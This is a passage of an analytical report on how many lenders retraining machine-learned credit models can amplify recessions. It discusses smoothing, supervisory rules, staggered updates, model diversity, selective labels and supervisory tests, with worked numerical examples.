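In the minimal loop, gradual adjustment delays lenders' reactions, but they add up to the same amount, so the total is still s/(1 − g). But a multiplier that falls in a recession makes the reactions smaller, which lowers g. If it cuts g from 0.5 to 0.25, the defaults that lenders cause after the one-quarter shock fall from 2 points to about 0.7. This benefit depends on the capital requirement being what limits lending. Gordy and Howells doubted that it always is, because large banks also set their own capital targets, which a regulator can't smooth by decree.

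At a workshop in May 2004, two economists challenged parts of this argument. Borio (2004), in *Comments on M. Gordy and B. Howells*, objected that capital requirements in Gordy and Howells's simulation did not affect lending, and lending did not affect the economy. Borio called this lack of feedback "Hamlet without the Prince". It amounts to setting g to zero in the minimal loop. The results therefore show how much each rule steadies capital requirements, but not how much it would soften a recession.

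Borio also doubted their benchmark. They judged each rule partly by how closely the smoothed requirement followed a bank's up-to-date estimate of the capital it needs. But if those estimates are lowest at the height of a boom, when risks are building up, following them closely isn't an advantage. Borio therefore wouldn't rule out through-the-cycle ratings, and suggested basing the smoothing on them. Banks could also publish the up-to-date estimate, which would largely answer the complaint that smooth ratings hide information.

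Goodhart, in *Discussant to M. Gordy and B. Howells*, agreed that banks should not smooth their estimates, and asked how anyone would know where in the cycle the economy stood. He criticised gradual adjustment for rewarding the worst bank and suggested averaging across all banks instead, but preferred a rule tied to fundamentals such as national output or, for mortgages, property prices. Because both tend to grow over time, the rule would have to use their change over some number of years, which Goodhart did not specify.

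There is still a good case for separating the risk estimate from the response to it, but someone has to judge whether a downturn is temporary. Under the multiplier, the regulator makes that judgment instead of each bank. The regulator has no stake in any one bank's capital ratio, but its mistakes affect every bank at once.

### Ranking and level in machine-learned models

A lender can make a similar separation within its own model by retraining often enough to keep the ranking of borrowers up to date, while using many years of data to set the average prediction.

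In the earlier example, a retrained model gave a waiter a PD of 7% and a nurse 3% during a recession. Suppose the average PD across all applicants is 4.5%, and the long-run average is 1.5%. The lender divides every PD by three, which lowers the waiter's to 2.3% and the nurse's to 1%, both below the 5% cut-off. The lender still accounts for waiters having become riskier than nurses, without rejecting everyone whose risk rose with the recession.

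If the model is right, though, seven in every 100 such waiters will default this year, not two or three. A lender that set interest rates using the adjusted, long-run number would lose money, so it needs the original 7% for prices and provisions. The long-run number is better suited to decisions the lender wants to keep steady, such as how much capital to hold. This is Gordy and Howells's argument applied within one lender.

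Fixing the PD of each grade doesn't keep the average PD steady, because borrowers can move between grades. Suppose grade A has a PD of 1% and grade B 5%, and 90% of borrowers are normally in grade A. The average is 1.4%. If a recession moves 30% of all borrowers from A to B, the average rises to 2.6%. A model that uses current account balances to assign grades will move borrowers in this way automatically. To hold the average steady, the lender would have to rescale every PD or keep a fixed share of borrowers in each grade, and the second method is what made capital requirements so uninformative in the simulation.

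Some lenders have no long-run data of their own to calibrate to. A company that began lending five years ago may have seen 1% of its loans default each year. If outside data show that one year in six is a recession and that defaults reach 4% in a recession year, the company can raise its average PD to 1.5%.

That corrects the overall level of the PDs but not the ranking of firms. In good years, firms fail mostly for reasons of their own, such as fraud or a lost customer. A model trained only on such years has no evidence that the hotel chain is riskier than the water company, and multiplying both PDs by 1.5 leaves them equal. Data from lenders that operated through a recession could help, as could a rule requiring the model to account for how much a firm's sales depend on the economy. A more flexible algorithm can't make up for the missing recession data, and it may find patterns that hold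 only in a boom.

### What European supervisors expect

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts common banking rules for the EU, opened a consultation on machine learning in banks' internal ratings-based (IRB) capital models with its *Discussion paper on machine learning for IRB models* (2021). In its summary of the paper, the consultancy Zanders notes that if a model's weights change often, a bank may struggle to classify the changes under the rules, and its validation staff can't feasibly check every version. According to its announcement (2023), the EBA returned to the classification problem in *Machine learning for IRB models* (2023) and repeated its earlier recommendations.

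The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has more detailed expectations. The ECB (2025) announced in July of that year that it had revised its guide to internal models to clarify the use of machine learning. In the current version, the ECB (2026) does not prohibit self-updating models, which it calls "dynamic". But a bank must justify using one, monitor how each update affects the results and prevent any material change from taking effect automatically.

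A significant change in how the model ranks borrowers counts as material, and banks need permission for material changes. They may not avoid this by splitting a large change into small ones, and their monitoring should detect when a series of small automatic updates has added up to a material change. In the example of the twenty lenders, these rules would probably stop a capital model from reversing its ranking of waiters and nurses between winter and spring without a review. But the guide's section on machine learning sets no minimum time between updates. It is meant to keep models understandable and under control, and any dampening of the cycle is a side effect.

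This restraint may loosen slightly. According to RegAlert's *Final Report on Draft RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026), the EBA has drafted standards that would reclassify many model changes as non-material, so banks would only have to notify supervisors of them. Redeveloping a model would still need approval.

The ECB's expectations about the level of PDs do more to dampen the loop. A bank must calibrate each grade, or the portfolio as a whole, to a long-run average of one-year default rates. The average must cover at least the latest five years and contain a representative mix of good and bad years. Where default rates follow the economy, the bank uses at least twenty years of economic data to determine the right share of bad years. If its own history contains too few bad years, it should normally adjust the average upwards and add a margin for uncertainty, which should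 be larger when more of the period is missing.

As a check, the ECB asks banks to compare the result with their average default rate for 2008 to 2018. This period includes the financial crisis and ends before the pandemic, when government support kept defaults unusually low. A bank with a lower long-run average has to justify or revise it, though the ECB says the 2008 to 2018 average is not a minimum.

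Anchoring estimates to a shared reference period makes them steadier but could also make banks' errors more correlated. If many banks use the same eleven years and the next recession is worse or hits different industries, they will all have underestimated risk in the same way.

The ECB also warns banks not to use the same data to train a model to rank borrowers and to set the level of their PDs without checking for bias. A flexible model fits its training data too closely, so it separates safe borrowers from risky ones more sharply in that data than in new data. PDs calculated from the training data can then be too low for borrowers who look safe and too high for those who look risky.

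These expectations cover models that banks use to calculate capital requirements. The ECB acknowledges that banks may update machine-learning models more often when they also use them for other purposes, and treats this as a source of added risk. A bank could therefore have a carefully supervised capital model that it rarely updates and another model for lending decisions that it updates often. It would have to explain why the two differ, but its lending could still swing with each update.

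### Margin rules at clearing houses

Clearing houses use a more direct form of smoothing. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if one of them fails. To protect itself, it collects a deposit from each side, called initial margin, based on how much prices have been moving. When markets become turbulent, the required margin rises and traders must find more cash within hours. Some of them sell assets to raise it, which can make prices move even more.

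The EU's Delegated Regulation 153/2013 required clearing houses to use at least one of three methods to limit such swings. They could add a buffer of at least 25% to the calculated margin and let it run down when requirements were rising sharply. They could give data from stressed periods at least 25% of the weight in the calculation. Or they could keep margin at or above the level implied by ten years of price data.

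Suppose a clearing house's unadjusted model sets margin at 4% of a position's value in calm markets and 10% in turmoil. Margin based on its stressed data would also be 10%, and margin based on ten years of data would be 6%. The table shows what a trader would pay under a simple version of each method.

| Method | Margin in calm markets | Margin in turmoil | Extra cash needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 4.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 points |
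| 25% buffer, fully used in turmoil | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0 points |
| 25% weight on stressed data | 5.5% | 10.0% | 4.5 points |
| Ten-year floor | 6.0% | 10.0% | 4.0 points |

Every method reduces the sudden demand for cash by making traders deposit more beforehand. With these numbers, the floor reduces it most but also costs the most, because traders tie up 50% more money in calm markets. Different numbers could change this ranking.

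None of the methods does much to reduce the margin increase in a very large shock. If turmoil raises the unadjusted margin to 16%, a trader needs another 12 percentage points without smoothing, 11 with the buffer and 10 with the floor. A simple weighted average of the current 16% and the old stressed figure of 10% gives 14.5%, so the trader needs only 9 more points. However, the clearing house then holds less than the 16% its own model calculates.

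The ten-year floor also depends on what happened in those ten years. The window included the 2008 crisis when the EU adopted the rule, but no longer did by March 2020, when the pandemic reached financial markets. A clearing house that relied only on the floor had gradually lost the data that kept the floor high, much like a lender whose data include no recession.

The buffer and the floor raise margin in calm times but, unlike through-the-cycle ratings, never push it below the current estimate in bad times, so they don't understate risk when it is greatest. A lender could likewise use the higher of its current PD and its long-run average. In the earlier example, its estimate would be 1.5% in ordinary years and 4% in a recession, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 3. The lender would never underestimate risk in the recession, but it would charge borrowers more or lend less in ordinary years and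 remove only a sixth of the swing.

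## Staggered retraining, limits on updates and model diversity

Smoothing makes every lender react less to new data. A lender or its model supplier can also change when it retrains, how far one update may move the model, which model it uses and which loans the model learns from. Each of these choices weakens a different part of the feedback loop, but researchers have tested few of them with many institutions at once.

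### Staggered updates

Suppose five of the twenty lenders, chosen at random, retrain each quarter instead of all twenty. Each of the five still gives new data a weight of 0.8, but the average estimate across the market moves one-fourth as far, so the effective weight, w, is 0.2. In the standard example, a recession adds 2 percentage points to the default rate for four quarters and the loop gain, g, is 0.5. Lenders' average estimate rises to about 1.4 points above normal by the fourth quarter, compared with about 3.5 when all twenty retrain every quarter.

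The shock still reaches every lender's data at once, but with staggered retraining, lenders no longer respond to it at the same time. Staggering also weakens the assumption that no lender keeps lending while others withdraw. In the first quarter, fifteen lenders still use their old models, so the electrician can probably get a replacement loan from one of them.

If all twenty lenders smoothed with a w of 0.2, each lender's estimate would rise by 0.4 points in the first quarter. Staggering produces the same average rise, but five lenders' estimates rise by 1.6 points and the rest don't change. If each lender could absorb only a 1-point rise, five would stop lending under staggering and none would under smoothing. The advantage of staggering is that some lenders always have an up-to-date estimate of risk.

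The effect of staggering also depends on how lenders are chosen to retrain. After four random draws, about 32% of lenders have not retrained and still use models trained before the recession, which partly explains why the average estimate reaches only 1.4 points. In a fixed rotation, every lender retrains once in the four quarters, and the average reaches 1.9 points. Random draws also slow the recovery, because a lender that retrained during the recession waits four quarters on average for its next turn, and one in ten waits more than two years.

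Lenders have a reason to retrain before their turn. By the third quarter of a fixed rotation, fifteen lenders have tightened, and the applicants they refuse all turn to the last five. Each of the five sees four times its usual number of these applicants and still prices their loans as if times were normal. On a $10,000 loan with a 45% loss in a default, a lender that assumes a 2% probability of default charges $90 for expected losses. If the true probability is 8%, it should charge $360. Moving early is even more advantageous in share trading, where a fund that updates first can sell before the others push the price down. Staggering is therefore unlikely to last unless a contract or rule holds firms to their turns.

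Adapting faster doesn't always help institutions, though. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) models institutions that adapt their algorithms while applicants learn to fake good features. When institutions adapted five times faster, the share of starting conditions that left them unprotected against faking rose from 30% to 52%. But this result concerns applicants who game a model, so it doesn't contradict the advantage of spotting a recession early.

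A staggered schedule can also fail if firms react to each other's updates. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), a study of retailers' pricing software, each firm updates at random times, and its rival also updates with probability q because the rival's software monitors the firm's website. If each of the fifteen lenders not drawn in a given quarter also retrained with probability one-half, about 62% of the market would retrain every quarter. The effective w would be 0.5, and the average estimate would reach 2.7 points.

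Another drawback of staggered retraining is that two electricians with identical records may get different loan decisions because one applied to a bank that retrained in March and the other to a bank that will retrain in September. A borrower who compares several lenders can benefit from this difference, but one who asks only their own bank may get the less favorable decision.

No published simulation appears to compare staggered with simultaneous retraining across many institutions. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) comes close. It simulates nine markets through twelve updates in which investors refit their forecasts to prices that their own trading produced, but both groups of investors refit in every round. The figures for staggering therefore come only from the minimal loop. Farina and Perdomo's stability result for random mixtures of past models offers little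 further support, because every lender in that setup uses a model from the same date.

### Caps, no-change bands and reviews

A lender can keep its retraining schedule but limit how much each update changes the model. Under a cap, the model's average predicted probability of default (PD) may rise or fall by no more than a set amount per quarter. Under a no-change band, the lender leaves the model unchanged while the observed default rate stays close to the predicted one. Both measures reduce how much institutions update on recent data, which the feedback depends on.

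The table applies these rules to the standard example. It shows how many percentage points lenders' average estimate is above normal and how many extra defaults their caution causes in total.

| Updating rule | Quarter 1 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 8 | Extra defaults, all quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lenders retrain freely | 1.60 | 3.48 | 0.45 | 8.0 |
| A random quarter of lenders retrain | 0.40 | 1.38 | 0.90 | 8.0 |
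| Cap of 0.5 points a quarter | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.36 | 4.5 |
| No change within a 1-point band | 1.60 | 2.56 | 1.54 | Keeps growing |

Staggering retraining, like smoothing, spreads the same harm over a longer period. The cap on updates nearly halves the harm, because the recession ends before lenders' estimates catch up, so they never act on part of the evidence. However, the cap also makes lenders underestimate risk during the recession. In the fourth quarter, the default rate is 2.75 points above normal, but they estimate that it is only 2 points above.

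This trade is worthwhile only if the recession ends. In the earlier example of high-street shops whose PD rises permanently from 2% to 8%, a lender with a 5% cut-off stops lending after one quarter if it updates freely. With the cap, it keeps lending for six more quarters. If it lends the shops $10 million a quarter and loses 45% of each loan that defaults, it fails to charge for about $1.1 million of expected losses on those $60 million of loans.

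A cap is also easy to get around. If it applies to each release, a lender that switches from quarterly to monthly releases can change its model three times as much in a quarter. If it applies only to the average PD, the waiter and the nurse can still swap places in the ranking. A capped model also still responds fully to new inputs, such as falling account balances.

The no-change band helps lenders ignore chance variation, and in the example it stops the estimate from rising after the second quarter. But it can also keep the estimate too high after the recession ends. In the example, the estimate falls to 1.54 points above normal and stays there, because lenders' own caution keeps the default rate 0.77 points above normal, which is close enough to their prediction that no one retrains. In general, a band can keep the estimate away from normal by up to the band's width divided by 1 − g, or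 2 points here. A compulsory update every year or so, whatever the data look like, would let the estimate move back toward normal.

Bands also synchronise lenders' updates at the wrong time, during a shared shock. In ordinary years, one lender leaves its band because a local factory closes and another because of a fraud, so they update on different dates. A recession pushes all lenders out of their bands in the same quarter, so they update together. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* describes the same pattern in retail, where a stock shortage triggers one shop's update but a surge in demand can trigger both shops' updates at once. Lenders could choose bands of different widths, but a large enough shock would still push them all out.

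A softer limit can be built into training as a penalty on large parameters. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies feedback in which each retrained model depends linearly on the one in use. It proves that a suitable version of such a penalty makes retraining converge, and that two consecutive updates are enough to measure the feedback. In the minimal loop with w equal to 1, if the estimate goes from 2 to 3 to 3.5 points, the second rise is half the first, so g is 0.5 and the estimate is heading for 4. This measurement is reliable only if outside conditions stay the same. If the recession itself worsened by half a point before the second update, the estimate would go from 2 to 3 to 4, and g would appear to be 1.

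*REFLEX* (Nagarajan and Ashok, 2026) applies a similar idea to dealers who retrain their pricing models on the trades that their own quotes attract. It uses a trading desk's past quotes and trades to estimate a number that predicts whether repeated retraining will settle (below 1) or amplify itself (above 1). In simulation, the predictions were within 8% of the measured values when retraining settled. However, the predicted threshold for instability was too high, at 4.70 on the paper's scale compared with a measured 3.17. When the estimated number was 1.21, ordinary retraining collapsed, while a "structurally anchored" version converged.

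This is the closest test of limits on updates, and it supports the idea that a constraint can stabilize an unstable loop. But a desk that studies its own history mostly sees the effects of its own actions, like the lender in the earlier example that tightened alone. No simulation with many institutions appears to have tested caps or no-change bands.

There is little evidence on the harm from stale models either. *Partially Performative Prediction* includes a credit-scoring simulation, based on 30,000 card holders, that compares ordinary retraining with a schedule of fewer releases. The outcome depended on whether the part of the data outside the lender's influence was also drifting. That fits the contrast between a passing recession and a permanent change, but the simulation has only one lender.

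A firm can also suspend automatic updates when a shock arrives and have people decide what to do. A reviewer may know something missing from the training data, for instance that a storm has delayed wages and employers will pay them next month. During the pandemic, bank managers used this kind of knowledge to override their models. But reviewers at different banks read the same forecasts and may reach the same conclusion.

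The alternative is to commit to a response beforehand. Aldridge and Krawciw recommend that funds with borrowed money set the losses at which they will automatically cut their positions, and that they do this in calm times and independently of the portfolio manager. That may save a fund from a forced sale at a worse price. But if many funds adopt similar thresholds, they will sell together, which could make the market less stable.

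### Different models at different firms

Institutions that use different models are less likely to respond to the same data in the same way. The clearest test of model diversity comes from insurance and involves neither AI nor retraining. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, modelled insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) facing rare catastrophes in four regions. Across the industry, firms used between one and four risk models, which were equally accurate overall but each underestimated the danger in a different region. For each number of models, the researchers ran 400 simulations of about 333 years and discarded the first 100 years of each.

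With one shared model, there were 4,212 events in which more than 10% of firms failed. The number fell to 3,013 with two models, 1,981 with three and 1,561 with four. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, so diversity mainly reduced how many firms failed at once. Compared with four models, a single model also left the industry with fewer insurers (four models had about 30% more) and about 50% more uninsured risks.

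Model diversity reduced large failures less than a larger margin of safety did. When firms kept half the margin, there were 22,486 large failures with one model and 10,323 with four. An industry with one model and the full margin was safer than one with four models and half the margin. The set-up also favours diversity, because the models' blind spots never overlap. Real models that learn from the same records probably have some blind spots in common.

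Heinrich and colleagues point out that a firm's interests can differ from the system's. An insurer benefits from averaging several models because their errors partly cancel, but the industry benefits when insurers use different models, so that an error in one doesn't cause them all to fail. In practice, firms were averaging less. A survey of insurers and reinsurers in Bermuda found that the share relying on a single supplier's risk model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share using all three main suppliers fell from 21% to zero.

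An ensemble averages several models inside one firm. If every lender copies the same ensemble, each becomes more accurate, but they all still make the same decisions. In the earlier storm example, each model has a 30% chance of mistaking the storm for a recession, and that mistake raises a typical PD from 2% to 8%. The example now also assumes that there are five independent models and that lenders refuse anyone with a PD above 5%.

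| What the twenty lenders use | Chance that all twenty refuse the borrower |
|---|---|
| The same single model | 30% |
| The same average of all five models | 16% |
| One model each, with four lenders per model | 0.2% |

The copied ensemble is wrong when at least three of its five models are wrong, because the average then reaches 5.6% or more. With separate models, eight lenders are still willing to lend when three models are wrong. The market's average estimate is the same in both cases, but the copied ensemble removes the disagreement between lenders that lets the borrower find another lender.

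Diversity may reduce accuracy, because lenders that must use different models cannot all use the best one. Suppose the best model has a typical error of 1 point and five independent alternatives have typical errors of 1.5 points. If lenders switch from the best model and spread evenly across the alternatives, the error of the market average falls from 1 point to about 0.67, but each lender's own error rises to 1.5 points, so few would switch voluntarily.

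In trading, choosing a different model for the sake of variety can greatly reduce returns. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a strategy, documented by Didisheim and colleagues, that uses language models to trade on news. Its Sharpe ratio, which measures average return against volatility, was 1.5 with a 110-million-parameter model and 4.1 with a 405-billion-parameter one. A fund that chose the small model because it was unusual would give up more than half of its return for the same risk. However, a crowded strategy earns less, so funds also have some reason to look for a different one, at least while markets are calm. The news strategy's ratio fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, which Didisheim and colleagues attribute to other investors using similar tools.

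How models differ matters as much as how many there are. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (Qiu and Han, 2026) divides an AI trader into two layers, one that turns market data into features and one that turns those features into a forecast. Traders who share the first layer can still disagree in calm times because they weight the features differently. Qiu and Han expect that disagreement to shrink under stress, since the traders overlook the same things. Twenty lenders could be in this position if they all bought one company's summary of each applicant's finances and each fitted their own scoring model to it.

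Qiu and Han designed a simulation to test the idea. It compares two groups of traders whose forecasts differ equally in calm markets, but only one group shares features. Other runs vary how much traders' learning speeds differ. In their draft, they present the extra danger from shared features as a hypothesis. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) also proposes, without testing it, that varied models, data and objectives make AI agents more likely to improve prices than to repeat a common story.

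Buying models from different suppliers may not make them different enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable language models may resemble one another because they learn the same features from overlapping data, or because developers tune them all towards answers that people like. Differences in information and objectives, such as using payroll data or a ten-year profit target, would probably last longer. But a lender has to pay for extra data, and a distant target means waiting longer to learn whether it was right.

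### Shock records and loans never made

A lender can also change what its model learns from a shock by flagging records from that period, so that the model can treat them separately. Suppose a lender trains on the past year, in which 2% of borrowers missed payments in each of three quarters and 8% did in the quarter when a storm hit. Without a flag, the model predicts that 3.5% will miss payments. With one, it predicts 2% when the flag is off and 8% when it is on. To choose between these predictions for today's applicants, someone must judge whether the shock is over, which is the hardest question. If every lender flags the same months and the change turns out to be permanent, they will all miss it.

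Refusals also distort the data in another way, because a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply each year, and 3% default in a normal year. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated default risk is above 5% and gives new data a weight of 0.8.

In the recession year, 8% of these borrowers default. After the first retraining, the lender's estimate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 3%, or 7%, so it refuses all 1,000 applicants the following year. By then the recession is over and 970 of them would have repaid. But the lender made no loans to this group, so the second retraining has no new data on it and the estimate stays at 7%. If the lender had seen their repayments, the estimate would have fallen to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 7%, or 3.8%, and the lender would have started lending to them again. Without that data, it may refuse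 them indefinitely, like the investors in Anand and colleagues' experiment who left the fund and stopped learning about it.

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that this problem can be as bad as a model's range of parameters allows, even if predictions have no effect on behaviour. In their example, every applicant would repay, but the current model refuses a group that makes up 90% of them. The lender therefore sees repayments only from the other 10%. Each retraining then favours a model that separates the groups as sharply as possible, and the lender becomes almost certain that the people it refuses would default.

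If a lender approves a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, it continues to collect data on whether they repay. Suppose the lender in the example approves 100 of the 1,000. It resumes lending to the group if four or fewer default, and the probability of that is about 82%. With 400 random approvals, the probability of resuming is above 95%. The measure reduces how much lending decisions worsen later data, though mainly by correcting the data. It does little for applicants who can't refinance, since most of them still get no loan.

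Approving applicants at random can lead to many more bad loans. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo approved in the usual way. That is about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have produced. A loan that borrowers can't repay may also leave them worse off than a refusal. A lender can limit the damage by making the random loans small or choosing them from applicants just below the cut-off, but it then learns little about applicants further down.

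Monedo's data also show that refusal bias can make lenders too optimistic. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained over 500 rounds on all the applicants it had accepted. When tested on past borrowers, its model seemed able to choose a group in which only 1.4% would fail to repay, but the true figure among new applicants was about 21%. The training data contained too few bad borrowers for the model to identify them. A lender that relied on the lower figure to expand quickly in a boom would suffer heavy losses, and its next model might then be more cautious.

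Some lenders estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, instead of making extra loans to find out. The gains in Kozodoi and colleagues' study were modest. Their own method reduced the share of bad loans among applicants the model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter raised the share to 31.4%. Doing this would be especially harmful after a recession, because the model would learn from each refusal to refuse similar applicants.

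Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more careful method. It sets a range for each refused applicant's chance of repayment, based on similar people the lender previously accepted, and penalises confident predictions within that range. In a lending simulation, the resulting model came closer than the alternatives to one trained on everyone's outcomes. A method that also reused data from earlier releases did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants, so keeping older data may not correct the bias caused by refusals. But the ranges depend on how quickly repayment changes from one kind of applicant to the next, which the lender can't learn from accepted applicants alone. The lender could find out by approving a few applicants at random.

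Both studies have only one lender. In a market with several, a refused applicant may borrow elsewhere, and credit records may eventually show whether they repaid. Those records won't help if every lender refused the same people.

### How suppliers release changes

When twenty lenders use one company's model, the supplier can impose several of these measures by changing how it releases updates. In a phased release, for example, it might move five lenders to the new version each month. This staggers the updates, and lenders can't race to update first because they don't choose their turns.

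A phased release also lets the supplier compare lenders using the new version with lenders still using the old one, which a lender can't do alone. Suppose the new version wrongly treats agreed payment holidays as missed payments, and approvals fall by 20% at the first five lenders to receive it and by 3% at the other fifteen. All twenty face the same economy, so the difference suggests the new version is the cause, and the supplier can withdraw it before the other fifteen receive it.

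The comparison is much worse at detecting feedback. If the first five lenders refuse loans to sound businesses, those businesses may lay off people who have loans with the other fifteen. Defaults then rise in both groups, so the difference between them understates the harm. Time also limits the comparison, because few suppliers would wait a year between phases to check a model's predictions of one-year defaults.

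Lenders can protect themselves by pinning a model version, which means keeping it until they choose to switch. Pinning spreads out the updates if lenders switch at different times, but if nobody switches, they all keep the same ageing model, as US mortgage lenders did with FICO Classic. If the supplier withdraws the old version on a single date, every remaining client has to switch that day, which could fall during a crisis.

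Advance notice of a model change gives clients time to test it, if they can tell which version they are using. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that firms record the supplier's model version with every output, and that contracts let them rerun a given version on test inputs. In one of their tests with synthetic data, a firm with this access detected a drift in the model's decisions 7 periods after it began, compared with 55 for a firm that could only watch costs and decisions. In markets, however, notice could backfire, because funds that learn a widely used model is about to become more cautious about a share have a reason to sell first.

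No published simulation appears to test phased releases, pinned versions or notice of updates across financial institutions. In the closest theoretical work, Nagaraj and Lee find that variety among AI agents and barriers between them can slow the spread of a fault from one agent to the next. Firms can reduce the risk from the shared model itself only by preventing the fault or depending less on that model. A phased release would keep a bad update from reaching every agent at once, but it can limit the damage only if someone notices the fault before the last group receives the update.

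## What supervisors can measure, require and offset

Supervisors mostly examine one firm's models at a time. In the standard example, they would check how well each of the twenty lenders' models ranks borrowers and how closely its predicted defaults match actual ones. All twenty models could pass even though the lenders together have a loop gain, g, of 0.5. This is possible because each lender's own contribution is too small to see in its data, and the defaults that the lenders jointly cause make their predictions look accurate.

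The FSB (2026) nevertheless wrote in its June consultation on AI practices for financial firms that responsible adoption reduces system-wide risks. That is probably true of coding mistakes, since fewer mistakes at each firm mean fewer in total, but it doesn't follow for correlated behaviour. The Cyber Risk Institute pointed out in its response that the FSB's own draft treats herding and procyclicality as systemic risks, which practices at individual institutions may not fully address. In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, called such practices "structurally ill-suited" to a risk that appears only in the aggregate.

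### How supervision can make models more alike

Rules and reviews can themselves reduce variety among models. EU banks that use their own capital models must regularly submit risk estimates for common benchmark portfolios, and supervisors follow up when a bank's estimates look too low. A bank with an unusual but sound model can avoid these questions by moving its estimates towards the average. To guard against this, the 2013 directive that created this exercise requires supervisors to look for unusually low diversity as well as unusually high, and it bars corrective measures that would standardise methods or "cause herd behaviour". That ban is hard to follow in practice because almost any question to an outlier encourages conformity.

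The tools that banks use to check their models can also be too similar. MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* calls this "correlated control failure". Suppose twenty banks have the same flaw in their models, and each AI checker has a 10% chance of missing it. If the banks use unrelated checkers, the flaw will go unnoticed at two banks on average. If they all use the same checker, there is a 10% chance that it will go unnoticed at all twenty.

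MSP Advisory recommends that a bank use a checker from a different model family and supplier, track how often it disagrees with the model it checks, and review the checker if it disagrees too rarely. This would cost little to try, but the supporting case study is a composite, not the record of a real bank. The exam-question studies also found that language models from different companies share many errors, so changing supplier may help less than expected.

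### Registers of models and updates

To learn how similar lenders' models are, a supervisor could start with a register of models that affect lending or trading. For each model, the firm would record the supplier, the main data sources, the last date covered by the training data and the date of the next planned update. The supervisor could then see in advance when many firms plan to update at about the same time. If lenders with 65% of the market planned to retrain in April, each giving new data a weight of 0.8, the market's effective weight on new data would be 0.52 that quarter, and the supervisor might ask some of them to wait.

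Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, but these don't show what data a supplier trained its model on or when it last retrained the model. In October 2025, the FSB reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked common definitions and comparable data.

The gap remained a year later. According to EconoTimes, Weistroffer's paper for the ECB called for better data on AI use and found that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. A register should therefore list the underlying model as well as its use. For example, one bank's tool for summarising loan files and another's for answering customers might both change on the day their common supplier releases an update.

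Better Markets wants the FSB to monitor the concentration of models, data and providers across the sector. Even a complete register of these would give only indirect evidence of similarity, because lenders with different suppliers may respond almost identically to a recession, and clients of the same supplier may have adapted its model in different ways.

### A common test for lenders' models

A supervisor could measure similarity directly by giving every lender the same borrowers to assess. No authority appears to have run the full version of such a test.

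1. The supervisor writes 10,000 fictional borrower records that resemble the market. They include every input that any lender's model needs, from payment history to account balances.
2. Each lender scores the records with its current model and reports the model's version.
3. The supervisor changes the records to reflect a recession, for instance by cutting some borrowers' pay. Lenders score them again without retraining. The change in the scores measures how a fixed model responds to new inputs.
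4. The supervisor gives all lenders the same file of loan outcomes from the recession. Each lender retrains a copy of its model in the usual way and scores the original records again. The change from step 2 measures the response to retraining.
5. Each lender applies its cut-off, and the supervisor counts the borrowers whom every lender would refuse.

The supervisor would repeat this for perhaps thirty scenarios, including false alarms such as the storm that delays wages. Because the supervisor wrote the scenarios, it can assign each borrower a true probability of default (PD) and subtract it from the lenders' estimates. This removes the common signal and leaves only the errors.

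The variance formula for N lenders can then give the correlation between their errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of one lender's error across the scenarios, and A the standard deviation of the market's average error. Rearranging the formula gives

ρ = (A²/σ² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

If σ is 1 point, A is 0.79 points and there are twenty lenders, ρ is (0.62 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.6. The supervisor should also report any bias that persists across all the scenarios, because the correlation leaves it out. If every lender overestimated risk by exactly 2 points in every scenario, A and σ would both be zero despite the serious shared mistake.

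The results depend on the assumptions in the supervisor's scenarios. If the supervisor assumes that restaurant workers recover quickly from recessions and the lenders assume that they don't, the lenders' shared "error" may be the better judgement. Thirty scenarios would give only a rough correlation. Lenders could tune their models to the test once they had seen it, so the supervisor would need new records each time. A model that relies on years of card transactions, for example, is hard to test on fictional people because the supervisor would have to invent realistic spending for them.

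The test measures how similarly lenders react, but not how much harm they cause. To estimate g, a supervisor must also know how many borrowers default because they were refused credit. Euro-area central banks already collect PDs for many company loans in a shared register called AnaCredit. They could compare firms whose main bank tightened sharply with similar firms whose bank did not, and follow both groups' later defaults. The German study of lending after Lehman's collapse compared firms' credit this way. Adding defaults would help fill the largest gap in the evidence.

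### Stress exercises with more than one round

A conventional stress test estimates how much each bank would lose in the same hypothetical recession. The banks' reactions don't change the recession, so the test has the same flaw Borio found in Gordy and Howells's simulation. In the standard example, such a test would assume a default rate 2 points above normal in each of four quarters. If the supervisor instead collected the lenders' responses after each quarter and recalculated the rate, it would be 2 points above normal in the first quarter, then 2.8, 3.3 and 3.6.

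The Bank of England has run an exercise of this kind for financial markets. About fifty firms reported how they would respond to a shock and then to one another's actions. Breeden argued in June that AI makes such work more important and should change how central banks do it. One possibility is a "digital twin", a simulation of the financial system in which copies of its participants interact. In an exercise based on questionnaires, managers have to predict what their models would do. Running the models themselves would be more reliable, provided that firms agreed to give the supervisor copies or to run the models on its inputs.

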